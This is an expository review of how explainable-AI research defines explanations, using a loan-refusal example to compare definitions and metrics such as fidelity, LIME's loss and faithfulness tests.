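# Definitions of explanation in explainable AI: accurate proxies, comprehensibility and the user's questions

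## What is being explained, to whom, and by whom?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who build them, supervise them, or are affected by the results. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the problem back more than three decades to expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from hand-written rules. Interest then slowed, and Miller attributes its return largely to many people's reluctance to use AI systems they had no reason to trust. Machine learning had meanwhile made the problem harder. Anyone could look up an expert system's rules, but a trained model consists of numbers, possibly millions of them, that a computer has adjusted to fit past data.

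Transparency requirements in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and AI Act add some pressure to explain AI outputs, although Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, points out that they do not require the same sort of explanation for every output. Researchers have produced many explanation methods without agreeing on what an explanation is.

Suppose a lender uses a trained model to decide on loan applications, and an applicant who is refused wants to know why. (Zhong opens with a similar applicant, who also wonders whether the decision was fair and what she could change to get a different one.) Two of the lender's employees, a compliance officer and the developer who built the model, also want to know why. The compliance officer has to make sure that the lender is not breaking the law, and the developer has to find out whether the model works as intended.

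### The decision maker, the explaining agent and the user

The decision maker is the system whose output needs explaining, here the lender's model. The user, often called the explainee in the literature, is the person who receives the explanation. The explaining agent, or explainer, produces the explanation and need not be the decision maker. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, give the example of a smart coffee machine and the home app that controls it. The app usually explains the machine, though the roles can switch. They present the separation of explaining system and explained system as a change from all existing definitions of an explainable system. That may be true of the formal definitions they compare, but Miller had already written of an agent explaining decisions "made by itself or another agent".

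In *Machine learning explainability in finance*, a Bank of England working paper, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) built a separate procedure to explain a model that predicts mortgage defaults. The procedure intervenes on the model's inputs and measures how much each one influences the output, without using the model's inner workings.

At the other extreme, the decision maker and the explaining agent are one system. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, which presents a toolkit of explanation methods from IBM, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) use the term "self-explaining" for a model that generates explanations of its own individual decisions. One method in the toolkit learns from past loan decisions and the reasons loan officers wrote for them. Given a new applicant, it outputs a decision and a reason in the kind of language the officers used. Because the model learned to produce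 both from examples, the reason might describe how it arrived at the decision, or it might only be what an officer would have written in a similar case. The same uncertainty applies to a self-explanation, which is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output. Arya and colleagues note that a self-explaining model's internal workings may still be unreadable.

The explainer is often a person, too. Software produces a chart, an employee of the lender studies it, and the applicant hears the employee's version. Zhong describes this as two separate acts of interpretation. An analyst interprets the evidence and passes on a selective account, and the recipient then interprets that account against a different background, possibly taking from it something the analyst didn't mean.

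### Black boxes and readable models

How much explaining the lender has to do depends on the model. According to *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018), researchers recognise only a small set of model types as easy to understand: decision trees, rules and linear models. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as whether the applicant's income is above a threshold, and each path through it ends in an outcome. A linear model gives each input a weight and adds up the results. Models like these are readable by design, or "intrinsically interpretable", as long as they stay small. With a decision tree, the lender could explain a refusal by pointing to the path the application took.

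AI decisions about credit are not necessarily opaque. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), an interview study of banks and supervisory authorities, describes a bank that assessed mortgages with a fairly simple statistical model of around ten variables and showed its staff the results as traffic-light colours.

A decision maker is a black box to an observer if its workings are unknown or inaccessible, or if they are known but too complex to follow (Mittelstadt, *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*). These two kinds of opacity need different remedies. If the lender keeps a simple model secret, disclosure would solve the applicant's problem, but if the model is an enormous neural network, publishing every number in it would not help her. The first kind affects firms as well as their customers. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues,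 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites a UK survey in which half of the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they use, because the models came from third parties.

A model that was not built to be readable can only be explained post hoc, by an explaining agent that analyzes it after training. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that most explanation techniques for large language models are of this type.

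Explanations also differ in how much of the decision maker they cover. A local explanation is about one decision, such as this applicant's refusal. A global explanation is about the whole model, for instance whether it tends to mark down people with irregular incomes. For Guidotti and colleagues, global understanding requires a person to be able to follow the entire reasoning that leads to every possible outcome. Mittelstadt thinks this is currently practical only for relatively simple models, and that people have to settle for understanding some part of larger ones. Local explanations are easier to obtain, but they may not apply to other cases. A short employment history might be decisive for one applicant and make no difference to the next, so a set of local explanations does not necessarily explain the whole model.

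### The forms an explanation takes

Feature importances are probably the most familiar form of explanation. A feature is a single item of input, such as income or years in a job, and the explanation scores each feature by how much it counted towards the output. The best-known method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), divides the credit using a rule from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of sharing a joint payoff among players. For images, the equivalent is a saliency map, which highlights the regions that mattered.

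Rules have an if-then form, such as "if an applicant has missed payments and has recently changed jobs, then refuse." The rules may be the decision-making system itself, or another program may have extracted them from a black box afterwards.

A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate a black box so that people can read it instead. Its fidelity is how often the two models agree. Surrogates can be local. For example, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes slightly altered copies of one applicant's data, runs them through the black box, and fits a simple model to the outputs. The user then sees which features weighed most in that simple model, so LIME builds a surrogate but presents a list of feature importances. Mittelstadt objects to calling a surrogate an explanation. He considers it a tool from which people can derive explanatory statements about the original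 model, and he argues that the common habit of using "explanation" for both the tool and the statements causes confusion.

Explanation by example points to other cases. A loan officer who wants to check a recommendation can look at what happened to earlier applicants with similar profiles. Arya and colleagues suggest that a doctor might likewise want to see known patients with the same diagnosis.

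A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be told that they would have got the loan with a higher income and everything else unchanged. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Ideally, a counterfactual changes the input as little as possible, but they add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since some things about a person are easier to change than others. A counterfactual reveals nothing directly about the model's internal logic, which is an advantage for a lender with trade secrets to protect.

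Last, an explanation can be text, meaning a sentence or paragraph in ordinary language. Text is a medium as much as a form, because a rule or a counterfactual can also be written as a sentence. The text may come from a fixed template, a person or a language model.

The boundaries between these forms are loose. Arya and colleagues group counterfactuals with saliency maps as explanations based on features, while *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) classes them as explanations by example. Both make sense because a counterfactual is an invented example that differs from the real case in a few features. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) has a longer list that includes explanations by concept, in which the model first predicts a concept that people recognise and then bases its output on it.

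### Different people, different purposes

Wachter and colleagues name three things an explanation might do for someone in the applicant's position. It might help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, or show her what to change to get a better result next time. An explanation can serve one of these purposes without serving another. For example, learning that the model would have approved her had she been ten years younger could give her valuable grounds for a complaint, even though she can't change her age.

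The compliance officer has a different problem, because unlawful discrimination can be invisible in any one case. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. Its inputs did not mention ethnicity, but it used surnames and places of birth in ways that lowered the chances of ethnic minorities and women. A rejected candidate could have studied her own result without noticing this. To find such discrimination, an officer needs to see how the model treats applicants in general. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but the division can't be strict, because the officer also needs to understand the applicant's particular refusal once she files a complaint.

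Developers want to find faults. A model can score well in tests for a bad reason. The standard example, which Guidotti and colleagues also retell, is a classifier that told wolves from huskies purely by the snow in the background. An explanation that shows the model's reliance on snow is very useful to a developer, who can retrain it. In one consumer-credit case from the interviews with banks and supervisors, model developers counted as the most important stakeholders for explainability, ahead of the people applying for credit.

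The same explanation can therefore succeed with one person and fail with another. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of telling someone that the lender refused person A because A's credit score was similar to person B's. This might help an engineer but would be of almost no use to an applicant. For this reason, IBM's demonstration of its toolkit, described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), uses different methods for the data scientist, the loan officer and the bank customer. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) also match tools to stakeholders in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*. The IBM pairings come from a constructed scenario, so they are better evidence of what designers expect customers to want than of what customers do want.

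### An object, an answer or an exchange

A sentence may explain the refusal to an engineer but not to the applicant. Researchers disagree about whether such a sentence counts as an explanation regardless of who reads it.

Many definitions treat the explanation as the thing the user receives, such as a tree, a chart or a list of scores. The influential definition by Guidotti and colleagues can be read this way. It calls an explanation an "interface" that is both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. Miller agrees that explanation has a product, but he defines it as an answer to a why-question, which implies that someone asked. He also counts as explanation the social process in which explainer and explainee interact until the explainee knows enough. Leue and colleagues similarly describe explaining as a process in which information passes in both directions,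 several times if necessary. In *SNAPE-PM* (2025), a work on explanations that adapt to the listener, the two parties construct the explanation together. The paper notes that most XAI research still provides static explanations, which stay the same however the user reacts.

Researchers disagree about whether these views are compatible. Zhong says that an explanation is both a process and a product. Mittelstadt, following the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, calls the two accounts incompatible but leaves the matter there because his survey of methods does not need to settle it. The question is harder to set aside for people who have to test an explanation, because what to examine depends on which view they take. If the explanation is an object, a researcher can compare it with the model without a user present. If it is an answer, she needs to know the question, and if it is an exchange, she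 has to observe it as it happens.

Suppose the lender sends the applicant a letter listing the factors that counted most against her. If an explanation is an object, the letter gives her one, provided the list is correct and she can understand it. If an explanation is an answer, whether she has one depends on what she asked. The list does not explain, for example, why her neighbour with the same income got the loan. If an explanation is an exchange, the letter only begins it, and she must be able to reply for it to continue.

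## How do the definitions of an explanation differ?

The lender's letter can be read as a finished object, an answer or the opening of an exchange, and the literature contains a definition of explanation that matches each reading. Other researchers define an explanation by what it does for the people who receive it. The definitions conflict mostly over whether an explanation must be true, whether anyone must understand it, and whether anyone must have asked for it.

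### An interface and an accurate proxy

Guidotti and colleagues start from a dictionary definition, in which to interpret something means to explain it or present it in understandable terms. They then cite the machine learning researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who define interpretability as the ability to explain or give meaning "in understandable terms to a human". They conclude that an explanation is an interface between people and a decision maker that is "both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans".

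The word "accurate" is slightly confusing, because Guidotti and colleagues later use "accuracy" for how well a model predicts cases it has not seen. A proxy needs fidelity to the model it stands in for. Suppose the lender's model wrongly rates people who move house often as bad risks. An accurate proxy has to repeat this mistake, since otherwise it would describe a better model than the one used to refuse the applicant.

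Comprehensibility is harder to define. Some of the work that Guidotti and colleagues survey estimates it from the size of a model, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of rules. They add that it depends on the user's expertise and available time. In an imminent disaster people need a simple explanation, whereas a loan procedure leaves time for a longer, more complete one. "Comprehensible to humans" therefore has to mean comprehensible to particular humans in particular circumstances, although the definition specifies neither.

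Just before giving their own definition, Guidotti and colleagues observe that the definitions they have borrowed treat the terms of an explanation as "self-contained", so that these terms "do not need further explanations". They don't object to this assumption, but it leaves no place for a follow-up question. For example, an applicant who reads that her "credit utilisation" was too high must already know what that means.

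In the same paper, Guidotti and colleagues say that an interactive explanation, one that people can query, is more usable than a fixed text. This is consistent with their definition, which calls an explanation an interface, something people operate, and does not rule out questions. But they list usability only among the further qualities they would like a model to have, so a fixed text that is accurate and comprehensible would already be a complete explanation.

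### An answer to a question

Miller treats the explanation that an explainer produces as an answer to a why-question. He takes his analysis of such questions from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. "Why did the model refuse the application?" consists of the word "why" and a yes-or-no question, "did the model refuse the application?", to which the questioner assumes the answer is yes. Miller then borrows a definition from James Overton, in which an explanation pairs the explanandum, the fact that the questioner takes for granted, with the explanans, the answer.

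On this definition, the lender's list of factors is only half of an explanation, and the other half is the fact it is meant to explain. The list may be a good explanation of why the model refused the applicant, but it doesn't explain why the model approved her neighbour, even though every item on it is true.

Miller allows that explanations can answer other kinds of question, including "what happened?" and "how did it happen?", but he considers why-questions the most demanding because they require reasoning about events that did not happen. Zhong has a broader list, in which the question may be a request for a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change or a global pattern.

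Miller also separates the answer, which he calls the product, from two processes. In the cognitive process, the explainer works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them. In the social process, the explainer and explainee exchange knowledge, usually until the explainee knows enough to understand the causes. His example is an imaginary image classifier that recognises only arthropods. A person asks why it labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, and it replies that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. In the example, spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, so the system has selected one difference from several. The person then asks how it counted the legs, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why it didn't consider an octopus. This conversation is the social process, and each reply in it is a product.

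The distinction removes some of the disagreement over whether an explanation is an object or an exchange, because the two sides may be using the same word for different things. It also shows that explaining can fail in two separate ways, since an explainer might find the right causes but communicate them badly, or be wrong about the causes despite communicating clearly. Miller describes the cognitive process as closely related to abduction, which means inferring the hypothesis that would best account for the facts, and the best hypothesis available to an explainer can still be false.

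### Explaining as a process or an act

Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, that no wording or diagram is an explanation in itself. It is a candidate explanation, and becomes an explanation only if it has a good effect. Whether it does depends on what the explainer offers, the situation, and what the recipient already knows, believes and is trying to do.

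So a description that nobody intended as an explanation can turn out to be one, and something offered as an explanation can fail to be one. Early expert systems "explained" a conclusion by printing the rules that had led to it, but Mueller and colleagues think people should have called this "knowledge verbalization". They suggest talking about explaining rather than explanations.

In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), Mueller, Veinott and colleagues describe explaining as a process by which "an explainee and explainer achieve common ground", meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. They advise developers to build explanatory systems instead of explanations, because an algorithm's initial output is rarely useful without instructions, comparisons or some way to explore further. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) recommends treating the generation of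 explanations as interactive in machine learning because this is perhaps the most useful way to treat it. This is a weaker claim than saying that explanations are interactions by nature.

If an explanation is defined by its effect on the user, a chart that leaves the applicant no wiser is not an explanation, just as a medicine that fails is not a cure, however good its ingredients. This means nobody can tell whether a chart is an explanation just by looking at it. Mueller and colleagues accept this, and it is one reason they want researchers to test systems on the people who will use them.

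The philosopher Peter Achinstein also thought of explaining as something people do, but he defined it by the explainer's intention. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) adapts his theory, first published in 1983, for software. In their summary, explaining is an illocutionary act, something a person does in speaking, such as promising or warning. The explainer intends to produce new understanding in someone by giving a correct answer with real content to an open question. In this sense, a lecturer could presumably explain a theorem to a student who fails to follow, whereas for Mueller and colleagues she would only have offered a candidate explanation.

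A definition that requires intention is awkward for anyone who wants to build explanatory software. Sovrano and Vitali say that Achinstein would not count filling in the blanks of a prepared answer as explaining, which seems to rule out most letters that lenders send. They also see a problem with the emphasis on questions, because students who know nothing about a subject have no questions yet. A university lecture therefore starts with an overview.

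Sovrano and Vitali replace intention with what they call archetypal questions, such as why, what for, how and when. In their view, software explains by giving pertinent answers to these questions and to whatever the user asked. It estimates which answers are pertinent from statistical patterns in large collections of text. The user moves through a network of linked overviews, and an explanation is the path she takes. This makes the theory programmable, but it loses much of what made explaining an act, because no overview is written for the particular user. Sovrano and Vitali reply that the path is still hers because she chooses it.

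### An effect on an audience

A definition can include the audience and still describe an explanation as an object. In *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) define an explanation as a representation of the reason why a system decided on an action, and require it to be "intelligible, understandable and acceptable by the explainee". They explicitly regard the explanation as an artifact. It may result from a dialogue, and people can then store and reuse it.

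Serafini and colleagues require an explanation to be "acceptable". They more likely mean that the user must be able to recognise it as a reason than that she must approve of it, since elsewhere they write of a rational system that human and machine share. An applicant might understand that the model marked her down for her age and find that outrageous. If she had to approve of the reason, a true account of discrimination would not be an explanation.

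A bigger difficulty is their remark that an explanation can be "independent from how the agent reaches such a decision", especially when the decision maker is a black box, which is hard to reconcile with their definition. If the lender's model refused the applicant because of her postcode, and an employee then wrote a sensible argument for refusing her because of her debts, most people would call that argument a justification. It might show that the refusal was reasonable, but it would not represent the reason the model refused her.

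The definition in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) still refers to the model. It defines explainability as reasoning applied to "transparent insights" into a system, which people interpret using their background knowledge in a specific context. The result is "a process that engenders understanding in a selected group of explainees". Transparency does not guarantee understanding, since a decision tree that the lender publishes in full can still be too large to follow.

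Sokol and Flach borrow a distinction between functional understanding, such as knowing that a switch turns on a light, and structural understanding, such as knowing about the circuit behind it. Someone who only wants her next application to succeed may be satisfied with functional understanding, but a developer looking for a fault usually needs structural understanding. Because Sokol and Flach place understanding on a continuous spectrum, their definition sets no point at which a decision counts as explained.

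### Separate principles, and the definitions in use

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), divides its requirements into separate principles rather than combining them in one definition. One principle is that a system should give an explanation, another is that the explanation should be meaningful to its users, and a third is that it should be accurate. The fourth concerns the limits of what the system knows and when it should operate at all. A system can therefore give an explanation that is incomprehensible, wrong or both, and an evaluator can record each failure separately. In the abstract of an earlier draft, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) state that no explanation fits everyone. They also used the principles to assess explanations given by people, as a baseline for comparison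 with machines.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles containing 121 user studies and counts the keywords in their definitions. In definitions of "explanation", the most common keywords were "decision" and "recommendation", with ten occurrences each, followed by "understand", "user" and "model", with seven each. The list also includes the verbs "describe" and "present", but not "question" or "answer". "Accuracy" occurs only in definitions of XAI, where it appears twice as a goal of the field.

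Word counts are crude evidence, because a definition can require an explanation to be true without using the word "accuracy", and some of these definitions mention reasons or causality. Even so, the typical definition in this literature seems to describe an explanation as content that a system presents to a user to help her understand. The explanations in the experiments are often less static than this suggests. Of the 85 articles that described their design in detail, 44 used an interface that let participants interact with the explanation.

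Zhang and colleagues also counted what the studies measured. Accuracy and fidelity came up 14 times out of 126, as often as usefulness. Satisfaction and understandability came up ten times each. Zhang and colleagues class the accuracy and fidelity measures as subjective, and their examples include asking participants whether a recommended tag was suitable. Participants can judge that, but they usually can't judge whether an explanation matches the workings of a model they can't see, so probably only some of the 14 measurements bear on whether an explanation is an accurate proxy.

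### Three test cases

The differences are easiest to see when a candidate explanation lacks something that one of the definitions requires. Suppose first that the lender fits a decision tree with many thousands of branches to its model. The tree imitates the model almost perfectly, but no person can follow it.

In another case, the lender tells the applicant that the model refused her because she has been in her job for only eight months. She understands this, finds it convincing and stops asking. In fact the model took no account of her job and refused her because of her postcode.

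Finally, suppose the applicant asks why her neighbour, who has the same income, got a loan when she did not. The lender replies with a clear and correct list of the three factors that counted most against her, but the list doesn't mention the neighbour.

The verdicts below are readings of how each definition is worded, and some of them are debatable.

| Definition | Accurate surrogate nobody can read | Convincing but false story | True answer to a question she did not ask |
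|---|---|---|---|
| Interface and proxy (Guidotti and colleagues) | Not an explanation | Not an explanation | Explanation |
| Answer to a why-question (Miller) | Bad explanation | Bad explanation | Not an explanation of what she asked about |
| Good effect on a person (Mueller and colleagues) | Not an explanation | Depends on the effect | Depends on the effect |
| Achinstein's act, as told by Sovrano and Vitali | Not an explanation | Not an explanation | Not an explanation, unless it also answers an unspoken question |
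| Acceptable representation of a reason (Serafini and colleagues) | Not an explanation | Explanation, if it need not reflect how the model decided | Explanation |
| Insight that produces understanding (Sokol and Flach) | Not an explanation | Not an explanation | Explanation, if she learns from it |
| Separate principles (Phillips and colleagues) | Bad explanation (not meaningful) | Bad explanation (not accurate) | Explanation, though perhaps not a meaningful one |

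The definitions differ least on the unreadable tree. Most exclude it because they require somebody to understand the explanation. Miller's wording is more lenient because each path through the tree contains an answer to a why-question, even though the social process of conveying that answer has failed.

The definitions differ on whether a true answer to the wrong question counts as an explanation, depending on whether they mention questions. The lender's list is accurate and easy to read, so Guidotti and colleagues have no grounds for rejecting it. For Miller, it explains something other than what the user asked about. Sovrano and Vitali's version of Achinstein is in between. They want software to answer questions that a user hasn't asked, because she may not know enough to ask them, but they would still expect it to answer the one she did ask.

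Whether Guidotti and colleagues can reject the false story as an inaccurate proxy depends on how they check its accuracy. Comparing its outputs with the model's would not be enough if people with short job histories mostly live in the postcodes that the model penalises. A surrogate based on job history would then agree with the model about most applicants while giving the wrong reason.

Mueller and colleagues include veridicality, or truthfulness, in their list of features of a good explanation, though they comment that inaccurate explanations sometimes work better for some users and purposes. But they also think a successful explanation should enable a user to predict what the system will do, including when it will make mistakes. An applicant who believes the story about her job will wrongly predict that she can get a loan in a year or two. Definitions based on effects can therefore include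 an indirect test of accuracy, but only if the chosen effect depends on the explanation being true, as correct prediction does to some extent and satisfaction doesn't.

### Does accuracy belong in the definition?

Philosophers have a version of this dispute that isn't about computers. According to *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), the central question is whether an explanation can contain radically false statements, meaning ones that are not even approximately true. Realists say it can't, while pragmatists, who make context part of what an explanation is, say it can.

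The best reason to side with the realists about AI decisions is that users cannot protect themselves from false explanations. The applicant can tell whether she understands the lender's letter, but not whether it is true, because she can't see the model. If accuracy is desirable but not required, a lender that sends her a readable letter that is false has still explained its decision, though badly, and she may spend two years acting on it. Mueller and colleagues warn that whatever makes an explanation persuasive can also lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. They add that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so feeling that they understand is a poor safeguard.

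In ordinary speech, though, an explanation can be false. People compare rival explanations of a plane crash or a disease before anyone knows which is correct, which would make little sense if only the correct one counted as an explanation. The same applies to a developer with two conflicting accounts of why a model failed. Mueller and colleagues mention a similar debate in economics, where models contain many deliberate simplifications, over whether a model has to be accurate to explain anything.

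Pragmatists often go on to argue that any account of a large model short enough to read leaves something out, so a strict requirement of accuracy might leave no explanations at all. But realists exclude only accounts that are not even approximately true, so they can accept a good simplification. They still need to say how close an approximation must be. Any cut-off for judging a surrogate that agrees with the lender's model on nine applications in ten would be somewhat arbitrary.

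*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) criticizes realism more directly. It calls an account by the philosopher Robert Nozick "almost entirely useless" for the practical explanations that people want from automated decisions, because it leaves out context and what the person asking already knows. This seems right about context, but it only shows that truth isn't enough to make something an explanation; truth could still be necessary.

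Sovrano and Vitali note that confusing the realist sense of "explanation" with a looser one, concerned with making sense of what we observe, leads to "purely semantic" disagreements. The disagreement between Guidotti and colleagues and Phillips and colleagues is probably partly semantic. The former would say that the false story is not an explanation and the latter that it is an inaccurate one, but both would tell the lender to stop sending it. For evaluation, separate principles for accuracy and comprehensibility are more informative, because a developer can work out what to fix from "accurate but incomprehensible" but not from "not an explanation".

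The definition matters when someone is required to give an explanation. If a rule requires the lender to explain refusals, but lets an explanation be unrelated to how the decision was made and doesn't separately require accuracy, the false letter satisfies the rule. The applicant, who can't check the letter, then has no grounds for complaint. Whoever writes the rule can prevent this by including accuracy in the definition, as Guidotti and colleagues do, or by making it a further requirement, as Phillips and colleagues do.

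## What makes an explanation an accurate proxy, and how is that tested?

A rule that requires the lender to explain its refusals accurately achieves little unless somebody can check the explanations. Checking them is harder because people use "accurate" to describe a model's accuracy about the world, a surrogate's fidelity to the model and an explanation's faithfulness.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reflects the process that produced the output. This is a stricter requirement than matching the model's outputs, because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons.

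Some researchers separate faithfulness from fidelity, but Schmid and Wrede (2022), in *What is Missing in XAI So Far?*, use both terms for how precisely an explanation captures the information the system took into account. According to *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), faithfulness has no universally accepted formal definition, but researchers distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people.

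### Counting agreements

Fidelity is the easiest to measure. Guidotti and colleagues calculate it in the same way as accuracy, except that the black box's output takes the place of the true answer. In its simplest form:

fidelity = (number of inputs xᵢ for which g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n

Here f is the black box, g is the surrogate, and x₁ to xₙ are the n inputs used to compare them. The comparison needs only the model's outputs for the applicants, so it can be made without knowing whether they would have repaid their loans.

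The following numbers are invented. An explaining agent makes ten altered copies of the refused applicant's data and runs them through the lender's model, which refuses seven. The agent then tries two simple rules as surrogates. One refuses anyone with high debts, and the other refuses anyone living in a listed postcode.

| Variant | Debts | Postcode | Model | Debt rule | Postcode rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
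| 1 to 5 | High | Listed | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 6 | High | Not listed | Refuse | Refuse | Approve (wrong) |
| 7 | Low | Listed | Refuse | Approve (wrong) | Refuse |
| 8 to 10 | Low | Not listed | Approve | Approve | Approve |

A fidelity score means little until one knows what a trivial surrogate would score. Here, a surrogate that always answers "refuse" scores 0.7 without containing any reason. The debt rule and the postcode rule both score 0.9, but each gets a different variant wrong, so they disagree on variants 6 and 7 and give the same answers for different reasons on the other eight. The lender could write to the applicant about her debts or about her postcode and report the same fidelity, though she would probably react very differently to the two letters.

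Variants 6 and 7 are more informative than the scores because the model refused both, which suggests that high debts or a listed postcode alone is enough for a refusal. A rule that refuses in either case scores 1.0. Even that score doesn't prove that the model uses debts and postcodes, because a third input, such as a credit bureau score, might happen to be bad in the same seven variants.

More data would make such a coincidence less likely, but it would not help if the inputs are correlated in the population. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether people will be arrested again after leaving prison. Both inputs are correlated with race in the datasets she has worked with, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race and produce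 the explanation that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin doesn't claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, only that the surrogate couldn't show that COMPAS uses it.

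### What LIME minimises

LIME, which explains one decision by fitting a simple model to altered copies of the case, has a more elaborate measure of agreement. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

G is a family of simple models, such as linear ones, and g is any member of it. The loss L(f, g, πₓ) grows as g and the black box f disagree more about cases near x, and πₓ measures how near a case is. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features a linear model uses, because the best imitation of f might otherwise be too long for anyone to read. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the g with the smallest total, L + Ω(g).

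For linear models, the loss is

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. Each z is a copy in the form the black box takes as input, and z′ is the same copy in a form people can understand, a row of ones and zeros showing which words or image patches are present. The black box's output f(z) is usually a probability, so the loss increases as g's output gets further from it. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures distance and σ is a width that the programmer sets. A copy identical to x has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as copies become less similar to x.

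Nearby copies therefore count for more, which would break the tie between the two invented rules. Suppose LIME has to choose between them, both are equally complex, and "refuse" and "approve" count as 1 and 0. Each rule's loss is then the weight of the one variant it gets wrong. If variant 7 has a weight of 0.8 and variant 6 has a weight of 0.4, LIME chooses the postcode rule because its loss is lower. But those weights depend on whether the distance measure D treats a change of postcode as bigger or smaller than a change in debts, and the lender's model doesn't determine that. A programmer who measured distance differently could get the debts rule instead, and the letter would then be about debts.

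Schmid and Wrede report a similar problem with images. LIME hides groups of neighbouring pixels to measure how the model's output changes, and its explanation varies with the method used to group them. They point out that the model worked on the unaltered image, so a faithful explanation of what it used should not depend on the grouping.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain this, because the colour is everywhere. If the black box's behaviour is very irregular even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating how well g fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) criticises LIME for not measuring the fidelity of the individual weights it reports and for not guaranteeing that g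 classifies x itself correctly. The user could therefore receive an explanation of her refusal from a surrogate that would have approved her.

### Deleting and changing features

A more direct test of faithfulness is to change the features that an explanation names and see whether the model's output moves. The two best-known versions compare the model's score for its decision, s, before and after the change. If R is the set of features that the explanation names, then

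comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the real reasons should lower the model's score. It also has low sufficiency, despite the name, because the real reasons alone should keep the score up. Someone testing a loan model can't simply delete an applicant's debts, so "removing" them would usually mean substituting the value from another profile, such as an approved applicant's.

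These tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this in general, and another invented version of the lender's model shows how it happens. The model starts every applicant at a refusal score of 0.2. It adds 0.6 if she has high debts, a listed postcode or both, and 0.1 if she has missed a phone bill. The applicant has all three problems, so she scores 0.9. One explanation names her debts and another names the phone bill.

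| Explanation names | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Phone bill | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The phone bill is the better explanation on comprehensiveness, because clearing the debts changes nothing while the postcode remains, but the debts are much better on sufficiency. Both results are correct, because comprehensiveness measures whether the refusal depended on the named feature, and sufficiency measures whether that feature was enough to produce it. An explanation that named both the debts and the postcode would do well on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.1.

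Explanations that attach a number to each feature can be tested more exactly. Infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues also analyse, uses these numbers to predict how far the score will move when the inputs change, and averages the squared errors. If an explanation credits the applicant's debts and postcode with 0.3 each, it perfectly predicts the effect of removing both. But it also predicts a fall of 0.3 if she clears only her debts, which would not change the score. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a related measure, the Faithfulness Estimate, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the explanation's importance scores agree completely with the model's responses, and −1 means that the features it marked as important were the unimportant ones.

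All of these tests run the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. If a grey rectangle covers the dog's head, the model's output could change because the head is missing or because the rectangle makes the image unusual. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls this a fundamental limitation of testing by perturbation. It also describes Fake-CAM, an absurdly wrong method of producing saliency maps that still outscored leading methods on existing metrics. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) retrains the model without the features that the explanation marked as important, so that their absence is no longer unusual. But retraining produces a different model from the one that refused the applicant, which is the one she wants to know about.

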